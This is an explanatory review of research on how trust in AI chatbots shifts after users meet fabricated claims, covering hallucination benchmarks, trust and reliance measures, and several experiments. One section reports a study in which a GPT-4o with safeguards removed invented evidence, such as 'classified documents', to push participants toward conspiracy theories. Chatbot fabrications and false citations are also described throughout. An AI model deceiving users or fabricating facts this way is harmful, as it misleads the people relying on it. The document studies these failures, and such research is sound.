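# How trust in AI chatbots changes after users meet fabricated claims, and whether the change lasts

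## What trust in a chatbot means and what counts as a fabricated claim

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and some of what they present as fact is false or has no source behind it. Researchers usually call this hallucination. It matters to many people, since *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. How these errors affect a user's trust depends first on whether the user notices them, and many are hard to notice.

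*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots in long conversations, gives an example of a fabricated claim with a real citation. A model told to cite its sources wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for testing AI models, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues that introduced the set. The paper exists and the citation details were correct, but Wei and colleagues wanted questions whose answers should not change over time. A reader who looked up the reference would have found it and probably stopped there, but would have had to read the paper to catch the fabrication. Nobody was misled in this case, because another language model played the user. Air Canada's chatbot, however, misled a customer about bereavement fares, Shao notes, and the dispute became a legal case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

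### False, unsupported and invented

A fabricated claim is a statement that a chatbot presents as fact but that is false or has no supporting source. The simplest kind is a plain false statement. When the British consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT "Do I need travel insurance?", it said that insurance is mandatory for visits to Schengen states, the European countries that share a border regime. Under the official rules, which are easy to check, insurance is mandatory only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need.

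In an unsupported statement, the chatbot attaches a claim to a source that does not back it up, as with SimpleQA. The claim may be true, but the reader has been given no reason to believe it. An invented citation refers to an article or court case that does not exist. This can be easier to catch, because a search for the title turns up nothing. Fan and colleagues check separately whether the reference exists and whether it contains the claim, and count the claim as hallucinated if either check fails. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to pick out and verify some 120 claims from ten chatbot responses, and few chatbot users will do anything like that.

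Some wrong answers are borderline cases of fabrication. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of 12,600 answers from six chatbots, includes a question about the share of Indian sailors in the world's merchant fleet. The question was based on a BBC Hindi article that gave the figure as 7%. The model answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, so its answer had a source, but the wrong one for the question.

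Computer scientists have good reason to keep such cases apart. Fan and colleagues exclude retrieval errors, stale training data and faulty reasoning from their definition of hallucination because each has a different cause. Users, however, can't see the cause. Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) describes a Washington Post investigation that found fictional races and misidentified candidates in AI-generated voter guides. Some chatbots had picked up misinformation from websites that were themselves AI-generated. A voter can't tell whether the chatbot made up a race or copied it from one of these websites. The broader definition is therefore more useful for questions about trust. It also covers experiments in which researchers write a false answer and present it to participants as the chatbot's, where "hallucination" would be the wrong word.

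### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust in a chatbot is a user's belief that its answers are accurate and dependable. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behavior, meaning that the user accepts an answer, changes their own answer to match it, or acts on it.

The distinction comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the machine influence the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or doing so takes more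 effort than it saves.

People's trust in a chatbot can also differ from how much they rely on it. A student with an hour left before a deadline may hand in a chatbot's answer that she half doubts. A lawyer who thinks highly of a chatbot may still look up every case it cites because the judge will check them too. So we can't conclude from a fall in questionnaire scores that people have stopped using the answers, or from steady use that they still trust the chatbot.

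Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See give examples of both. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In a case of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefit.

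For a chatbot, calibrated trust means trust that matches how often the chatbot is right on the kind of question asked. Suppose a chatbot is right 99 times in 100 about well-documented subjects and 40 times in 100 about obscure ones. A user who asks equal numbers of both and expects about 70% of all answers to be right has the correct average, but trusts the chatbot too little on well-documented subjects and too much on obscure ones. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the machine, or a particular time, rather than to the machine as a whole. Someone who lets a chatbot fix grammar but checks its citations shows high functional specificity.

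### Why fluent text is a poor guide

A chatbot's fluent, detailed answer is not a reliable sign that it knows the subject. People judge one another's knowledge partly by how they talk, and a colleague who can name a paper's author, year and finding without hesitating has usually read it.

The language model behind a chatbot generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from statistical patterns in its training data. The same process produces correct and wrong sentences, with the same grammar and the same confident tone. A model easily learns forms that recur, such as the format of a citation, which appears in the training data an enormous number of times, but the content of a little-read paper may appear there only once or not at all.

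Fan and colleagues check computer code for inventions such as read_jsonl, a command that does not exist in pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis. The name looks right because it follows the same pattern as real pandas commands. A programmer who runs the code gets an error message, but someone reading a fabricated account of a medical guideline does not.

Shao suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone make hallucinations credible, and cites work in which users based their trust on such cues and often overlooked accuracy when nobody corrected the answer. Shao calls the persuasiveness of hallucinations speculative and says it needs testing. The argument about fluency shows that tone carries little information about accuracy. Experiments in which nobody points out the false answers are needed to measure how far people believe them.

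### How often chatbots fabricate in late 2026

There is no single rate. Published error figures from 2026 run from 4% to 60%, largely because they count different things.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those that got a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or an admission of ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates, at 4%, which means they rarely give a wrong answer when they lack the correct one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of questions correctly at its highest setting. It also has the best net score, 67, which is calculated by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. Those two numbers imply that it answered about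 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% that it did not get right.

Users don't see questions sorted this way, though. They need to know what share of the answers given are true, which for Fable 5.2 is roughly 87%, excluding partial answers.

These scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. By spring 2026, it reported a score of 33 for the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The current version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, but the leader still scores 67. A level of trust that suited the best chatbot of late 2025 would be too low for the best one a year later.

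Chatbots hallucinate more on harder questions. *HalluHard* has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, many of them about niche material, and follows each with further turns of conversation. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. Anthropic has since replaced that model, so the percentages are out of date, but the patterns are still useful. Rates rose later in a conversation, as early errors fed into later answers, and web search reduced invented references more than it reduced invented content attributed to real references. Fan and colleagues note that on an older test about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models had rates as low as around 1%, even without web search. Shao cites a similarly low figure, 0.6% invented references, for ChatGPT on scientific topics with a broad consensus,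 but calls that evidence episodic.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers more than 150,000 chatbot answers to questions about the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in some way, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Error rates varied more between chatbots than between questions. On voting, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one answer in ten, Copilot in one in four and Claude in one in three.

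Claude ranked first in one test and last in the other. The tests may have used different Claude models, and recalling settled facts is a different task from keeping up with this year's deadlines. Whatever the reason, if a user had trusted Claude on polling dates because it did well on general knowledge, that trust would have been badly calibrated.

The same chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (Full Fact, 2026) reports the first results. Models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic topics. But they also presented old policies or figures as current,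 gave rules for one UK nation as if they applied to all four, and in a handful of cases answered inconsistently. The chatbots had done worse in an earlier test, in August, on fake images and false claims circulating online (Full Fact, 2026). Several models passed on misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles about it.

Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. Such a failure can be a refusal or a partial answer, so 57% is at best an upper limit on the rate of fabrication.

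### Two opposed predictions

Psychologists studied how a machine's errors affect trust well before people began to consult chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. In the first, 361 participants played the role of a business-school admissions officer and had to predict how well real students had done. Three groups began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw the model's forecasts, made their own, or did both, and then learned each student's actual result. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus over ten new cases.

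Choosing the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the human forecasts. But people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 2.49 among those who had seen only its forecasts, against 3.04 in the group with no practice. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Dietvorst and colleagues named the effect algorithm aversion and attributed it to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

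Some of the lost confidence was justified, since the model's forecasts in the practice rounds missed by 23 percentiles on average, and some participants may have expected them to be near-perfect. But the participants' own forecasts missed by 27, so they were wrong to trust themselves over the model. The studies leave open how long the aversion lasts, because the laboratory versions took only about 20 minutes.

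For chatbots, this predicts that a user who catches a fabricated claim will rely on the chatbot much less, perhaps less than its record warrants. But those participants saw the true result after every forecast, and chatbot users rarely get such feedback. That difference leads to the opposite prediction. A user who never discovers the error has no reason to trust the chatbot less, and each smooth answer may even increase their trust. People also seem to favor algorithms to begin with. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and pointed to everyday reliance on tools such as Siri and Google Search. In the admissions study, too, participants who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 versus 2.70).

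The two predictions conflict only if errors are equally visible in both cases. Algorithm aversion concerns flagged exposure, in which someone tells or shows the user that a claim is false, while continued trust concerns unflagged exposure, in which nobody does. A person who has met twenty fabrications but learned of only one could fit either prediction, depending on which one it was and its consequences. Losing trust is also not the same as judging better. The people who abandoned the statistical model did so after seeing it make real errors, but they bet on the worse forecaster.

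## How a change in trust is measured, and where the measures fail

To tell lost trust from better judgment, researchers need to know what people believe about a chatbot, what they do with its answers, and which of the answers are true. Few studies record all three. Some use questionnaires, some record whether people accept the chatbot's advice, and some record whether they check it. The same person can look trusting on one measure and wary on another, so the result depends partly on the choice of measure.

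### Questionnaires

In a typical questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I believe that AI will produce output that is accurate", an item in *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of public attitudes to AI. Researchers average the ratings into a score. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) tested a six-item scale on 1,000 Americans. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) built a ten-item scale from 68 interviews and a survey of 934 people.

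These scales don't all measure the same thing. Lai and colleagues' items cover how capable the AI seems, how well it responds to the user, and whether its explanations and sources give grounds for trust. Other scales they list cover honesty and good intentions, or whether the AI seems to understand the user's feelings. An invented citation should lower a user's rating of a chatbot's competence, but the user may still find it as friendly as before. Averaging the two ratings will understate the loss.

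Some scales also mix trust with reliance. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, the general trust score combines beliefs about AI assistants with willingness to follow their advice and share information with them.

Another problem is that nobody can tell whether a score such as 4.2 out of 7 is too high. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this by showing participants a question with a chatbot's answer and explanation, and asking them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. If their estimates average 80% but only 60% of the answers are right, they trust the chatbot too much.

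### Acceptance of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer matches the chatbot's, but people can agree with a chatbot without relying on it. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants picked the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. They had not first answered on their own, so we can't tell how often they would have chosen the same answer without the chatbot.

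Most researchers have participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used this sequence. With it, researchers can count how often people switch answers and sort the switches by whether the advice was right. A count alone doesn't show whether people relied on the AI too much, by giving up a correct answer for its wrong one, or too little, by keeping a wrong answer after seeing its right one.

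When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, write as:

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

A is the person's first answer, R is the recommendation and B is the person's second answer. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it in full. Suppose a user guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, a chatbot wrongly says 1890, and the user settles on 1880. The user has moved 30 years out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.75. (The canal opened in 1869, so the wrong advice has moved this user from 19 years off to 11. The formula can't show that, because the true date does not appear in it.)

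In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. A final estimate close to the model's could come from someone who moved a long way toward it or from someone who had started nearby. Only the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moved as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the model's, distinguishes the two.

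Studies typically find that people give advice an average weight of about 0.3, according to Love and colleagues, so they tend to favor their own judgment. But the average can mislead, because a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% also averages 0.3, without ever settling on an answer in between. The average also doesn't show which answers the person adopted, which is a serious gap for research on fabricated claims. Love and colleagues recommend looking at the whole distribution of weights.

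The formula is also unreliable when the advice is close to the user's first answer, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. If the user first answers 1888, the chatbot says 1890 and the user changes to 1884, the weight is −2. The interpretability study used absolute values, which would turn this into +2 and count a move away from the advice as a move toward it.

Trust is harder to measure with chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the older measures assume one piece of advice and one decision, whereas a chatbot user may go back and forth for an hour and keep half a paragraph. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final draft, and planting errors to see which ones people catch. Asking people for their answer both before and after they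 see the advice may also understate everyday reliance, because someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, while people often consult a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet.

### Checking

A user who looks up a chatbot's claim is at least not taking it on faith. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer. Some answers came with citations, and the website recorded when participants hovered over a citation to see its address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%), although 42% of those who were shown citations checked at least one.

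Checking was correlated with lower trust, but the direction is unclear. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, or people may have lost trust because of what they found when they checked. The second explanation is quite possible here because the researchers had replaced some of the citations with random ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people could look at the evidence behind an AI's advice, one participant described checking because of doubt: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

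Records of checking are also incomplete. A user may see a web address without reading the page, or check a claim in another window or with a colleague. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which looks for signs of scrutiny in real chatbot conversations, notes that conversation records show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Someone who doesn't check may trust the answer, know it already or not care whether it is right.

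### Calibration error and discernment

Calibration error measures how far people's confidence is from the chatbot's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues sort judgments into groups by stated confidence. For each group they take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

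Here nₘ is the number of judgments in group m and N is the total. Suppose a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 60% confident in another 40, of which 26 are right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

A user can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot described earlier, which is right 99% of the time on well-documented subjects and 40% on obscure ones, averages 69.5% over equal numbers of both. A user who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right therefore has a calibration error of only half a point, but the error is about 30 points when calculated separately for each kind of subject.

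Steyvers and colleagues therefore also paired right answers with wrong ones at random and calculated how often people were more confident in the right one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored about 60% when they read the chatbots' ordinary explanations.

When people either accept or reject answers, the matching measure is discernment, the share of true answers they accept minus the share of false answers they accept. Misinformation researchers use it widely. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) calculated a version of it from accuracy ratings in 67 articles with 194,438 participants. They also measured skepticism, which is whether people make larger errors on true news than on false news.

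An example shows why both are needed. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Before meeting a fabricated claim, a user accepts 95% of the true answers and 90% of the false ones. Afterwards, the user accepts 75% of the true answers and 70% of the false ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted (of 90) | 85.5 | 67.5 | −18 |
| False answers accepted (of 10) | 9 | 7 | −2 |
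| All answers accepted | 94.5% | 74.5% | −20 points |
| Discernment | 5 points | 5 points | 0 |

If we take acceptance as a sign of trust, trust has fallen by 20 points. A study that measured only false answers would correctly report that the user accepts fewer of them. But discernment has not changed, and the user now rejects 18 more true answers and only 2 more false ones. This helps the user only if accepting a false answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a true one, which might be so for a drug dose but is unlikely for a film recommendation.

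Pfänder and Altay found something similar with real news. People were much more skeptical (by 0.78 standard deviations) of headlines that went against their politics than of headlines that suited them, but their ability to tell true from false did not differ significantly between the two.

Discernment also has a weakness, because it treats a gap of 5 points between acceptance rates the same wherever the gap falls. Psychologists who use signal detection theory, as in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, distinguish between a person's ability to separate true from false and their threshold for accepting anything. Their measure of ability, d′, places both acceptance rates on a bell curve before subtracting, so the same gap counts for more near 100% than near the middle. In the example, d′ falls from 0.36 to 0.15, so by this measure the user has become a worse judge as well as a warier one.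 The difference in shares is easier to translate into consequences, since the user loses the 18 true answers whichever measure is used, but researchers should report the two acceptance rates so that readers can calculate both measures.

### When people say one thing and do another

The choice between questionnaires and behavioral measures matters because questionnaires don't always predict behavior well. Love and colleagues cite one study that found a strong relationship between stated trust and behavior, and others in which the two did not match, which one team called a "trust reliance paradox". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust scores followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice.

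In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of the two diverging. PaperTrail is an interface that breaks a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches them to passages in research papers, and shows which claims lack evidence and what the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to sources. They rated their trust in the language model after each task.

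Trust was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22 without it, a statistically significant difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44). The researchers measured reliance by how much of the AI's draft remained in the final text, on a scale where 1 means no edits. Reliance did not fall, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is not a significant difference.

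A lack of time probably explains part of this. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and over half the participants complained of time pressure. One participant did not believe everything the AI said but thought it "close enough to complete the task at hand".

The result is weaker than it looks, however. With 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in editing. The researchers had excluded 12 of the 38 who finished, for rushing, typing gibberish or being held up by the slow system. Their measure also counts words and not the quality of edits, so deleting one fabricated claim would barely register, even if it was the only edit the draft needed. The fall in trust may also be partly due to the cluttered screen rather than the evidence. Participants found PaperTrail significantly harder to use, and those who found an interface easier to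 use tended to trust the model more.

Self-confidence also affects whether people take advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer science and logic questions, discuss some of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer, and then answer again. In all four experiments, people who disagreed with the advice were more likely to be persuaded if they had been less confident in their first answer. Someone who has no idea of the answer may take advice from a source they consider poor because their own guess seems no better.

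### What can distort the results

Even a good measure can give a wrong result in a badly designed study. Most of the problems below can arise within a single session. Studies that follow people for weeks have the added problem of participants dropping out.

Participants may guess what the researchers are looking for. If researchers show people a false answer, correct it and immediately ask how much they trust the chatbot, the expected reply is obvious. This exaggerates the loss of trust, probably more on questionnaires than in decisions with money at stake. A hint at the start can instead make the loss look smaller. Jones and colleagues' consent form said that the study involved some deception, and people who expect a trick may begin with less trust to lose. Everyone in an experiment gets the same form, so it should not create differences between groups, but it may lower trust overall. A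 control group alone doesn't stop the correction from influencing the replies, because only the people who see the correction get the clue. It is better to hide the false answer among ordinary tasks, pay people for correct decisions and ask at the end what they thought the study was about.

A control group is also essential for separating the effect of a fabricated claim from everything else that happens between the first and second measurements of trust. Boredom and slow software lower the ratings and exaggerate the loss, while growing familiarity with the chatbot may raise them and hide it. To account for these influences, researchers can randomly assign some people to see only true answers and give them the same questions at the same times. If trust falls by 0.8 points among those who met the fabrication and by 0.3 among the others, the fabrication accounts for 0.5 points of the loss.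 Jones and colleagues faced a similar problem. Participants learned the correct answers in their first experiment but not in their second, and because the two took place at different times, the participants could have differed in other ways. The researchers ran a third experiment that randomly assigned who learned the answers, and got the same pattern.

Regression to the mean appears when researchers select people for their extreme scores. If they recruit only users who rate their trust above 6 out of 7, some of those users will have been in an unusually trusting mood. Their ratings will drop next time even if the chatbot makes no mistakes, which exaggerates the loss of trust. Selecting the most distrustful users hides the loss, and following up only those who lost the most trust produces an apparent recovery that may not be real. The same thing can happen when researchers select questions.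 In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested people on the question that each had most confidently answered correctly. Confidence in those answers averaged 95%, and would probably have dropped somewhat on a second asking anyway. Comparing groups chosen in the same way removes the problem, since this drop should be equal in all of them. Researchers can also use one set of ratings to select people and a fresh set as the starting point.

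High starting scores leave little room for trust to rise, which can make it look easier to lose than to gain. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, a chatbot persuaded people to accept its answer in 83% of first-round disagreements. After it had been right four times in a row, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. The researchers took this as evidence that trust starts high and is lost rather than gained. But the first rounds contained more true answers than the last, and a fairer comparison, not planned in advance, showed a significant rise from 74% to 90%. A scale that stops too low can also hide a loss. If the top score is 7, a user whose trust is well above the level needed to choose it can lose some and still choose 7. Harder questions help, as do finer scales, such as a probability from 0 to 100%.

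Many experiments use chatbots that are wrong far more often than real ones. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which their chatbots were right only 50–63% of the time, and Jones and colleagues' chatbots argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. This is partly practical, because if a chatbot made one mistake in 100 answers, most people who saw 40 answers would see no mistakes. But participants' expectations come from everyday use, where chatbots do better on most questions, and participants have little way of knowing that the researchers picked hard ones. Such studies therefore exaggerate how much people overtrust chatbots in daily life and, if the researchers reveal the errors, probably exaggerate the loss of trust too.

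A high error rate also makes suspicion look more useful than it is. If the chatbot in the example above had been right on 50 answers instead of 90, the same change in the user's behavior would have made them miss 10 true answers and avoid 10 false ones, which sounds like a fair trade. Researchers can match the error rate to that of a real chatbot on the same kind of question, or vary it between groups and see whether the result holds. Using a real system also helps, but the AI was simulated in about a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

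Finally, a question about trust may not make clear what it refers to. After a false answer about a medicine, a user may stop believing that answer, the chatbot, or AI in general. A question about AI in general will understate the loss of trust if the user blames only the one answer. It can also overstate how far distrust has spread if the user is still thinking of that answer. In the PaperTrail study, participants answered the first questionnaire about a language model they had recently used for their own work, and the later ones about the model in the experiment. A drop from the first to the later ones would therefore not show that anyone had changed their mind. Martin-Boyle and colleagues rightly compared only the later ones, but warn that people may still have confused the model with the interface.

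Some researchers name the system in each statement, as in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI that detects skin cancer, separately measures people's general tendency to trust AI, their trust in that system and their trust in its individual predictions. In the health study mentioned earlier, people also rated their trust in AI and in search engines for each of five kinds of task, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other. If a fabricated claim lowered both ratings equally, the difference would not change, and the user would have become more suspicious of online information in general, not just of the chatbot.

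## Experiments in which nobody points out the fabrication

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on the prediction that trust holds steady or rises when users don't notice a fabricated claim, though most were designed to study other topics, such as persuasion or web search. None found that an unnoticed false answer lowered trust, but only two measured self-reported trust both before and after the answer.

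### Trust after a persuasive falsehood

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 out of 100 were kept in the study. They then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Before and immediately after the conversation, they rated the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Nobody had yet told them that the chatbot might have misled them.

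In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed and whose instructions allowed it to invent evidence. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The chatbot told them about "classified documents" and laboratory findings of metals in the air, and by the end the participant was 99% sure. On average, belief rose by 13.7 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

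Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.51 points among those who heard the case for the theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. The difference of 0.14 is statistically significant but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, the difference was about the same size and only just significant.

No group heard only true claims, so the 0.51 rise cannot be attributed to the false ones. Another AI system checked the chatbot's claims and scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. In the first experiment, 19.7% of the claims for the theories scored below 40, as did 10.0% of the claims against them. At around 40 claims per conversation, that is roughly eight dubious claims when the chatbot argued for a theory and four when it argued against one. There was also no group that talked with the chatbot about something harmless,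 so some of the rise may come simply from spending a few minutes with an articulate and attentive program.

The third experiment, with 818 people, helps to separate these explanations. Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the arguments for and against the theory scored almost the same for accuracy (90 and 91). Trust still rose in both groups, and slightly more among people who heard the case for the theory. So the extra trust probably had less to do with false claims than with agreement. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so a chatbot that argued against the theory was contradicting them. In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and no more biased. They also rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84) and said it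 gave them more new information.

In the experiments, a conversation containing several false claims did not reduce people's trust in AI. But the question was about AI in general, and their trust in that particular chatbot may have changed more.

Costello and colleagues did not measure trust again after the debriefing, so we don't know whether people who had heard the case for a theory kept their extra trust in AI. These participants read a notice that the chatbot may have given them false information, then talked with a second chatbot that corrected the claims one by one. Afterward they rated only their belief in the theory, which in the first experiment fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Their trust in AI could have fallen because one AI had deceived them, or lasted because another had corrected the false claims.

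### Wrong advice and confidence

The conspiracy experiments measured trust but not reliance, while *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured reliance but not trust. Following a chatbot that is usually right is reasonable, so the researchers looked for questions that it would almost always get wrong. They chose small visual details in films, which people rarely write about online, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, got nearly all of them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash also failed on Monica's vehicle but often answered the other questions correctly.

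Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six of these questions and could decline any of them, for example by writing "I don't know". Some could ask an AI tool for advice. In the first experiment, people without the tool declined 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. In a repeat that used pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the last three experiments, half the participants also won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither won nor lost money if they declined to answer. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

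| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

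As well as giving answers to people who had none, the AI led people to get questions wrong that they would have got right without it. In the fifth experiment, with no money at stake, 27% of answers were correct without AI and 7% with it. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the advice must have prevented about three quarters of the correct answers they would otherwise have given, whether from memory or by a lucky guess.

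Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Without AI and with no money at stake, their confidence averaged 29.6 and they were right 28% of the time. If we read the scale as a probability, their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 and they were right 10% of the time. A little of this difference may arise because more people declined to answer without AI, and so reported low confidence. Even if everyone who declined without AI had reported zero, the rest of that group would have averaged only about 36.

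Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give advice a weight of about a third, which is much less deference than this. The questions' difficulty is probably part of the reason, since people who are unsure of their own answer are easier to persuade, even in the experiment where Jones and colleagues never revealed the right answers.

Paying for right answers made people more careful. In the third experiment, participants offered ten cents per right answer asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without the bonus, and got more answers right. The basic fee was only £0.30, so six right answers would have more than doubled a participant's pay. Some people evidently had doubts about the AI, or knowledge of their own, that they used only when money was at stake. Even with the bonus, participants were 73.5% confident on average and right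 17% of the time.

The researchers didn't ask participants whether they trusted the AI, so the experiments don't show whether they did. Marcoccia and colleagues list trust as one explanation among several. Seeing an answer on the screen may also make people less reluctant to commit to one, or its fluency may keep them from considering whether they know the answer. With nothing at stake, participants might copy the AI's answer just to get through the survey, although that would not explain their high confidence in it. No group received correct advice, so we can't calculate discernment. Shaw and Nave, whose 2026 experiments Marcoccia and colleagues summarize, did vary the AI's accuracy without telling participants. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

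### References, fluency and marked uncertainty

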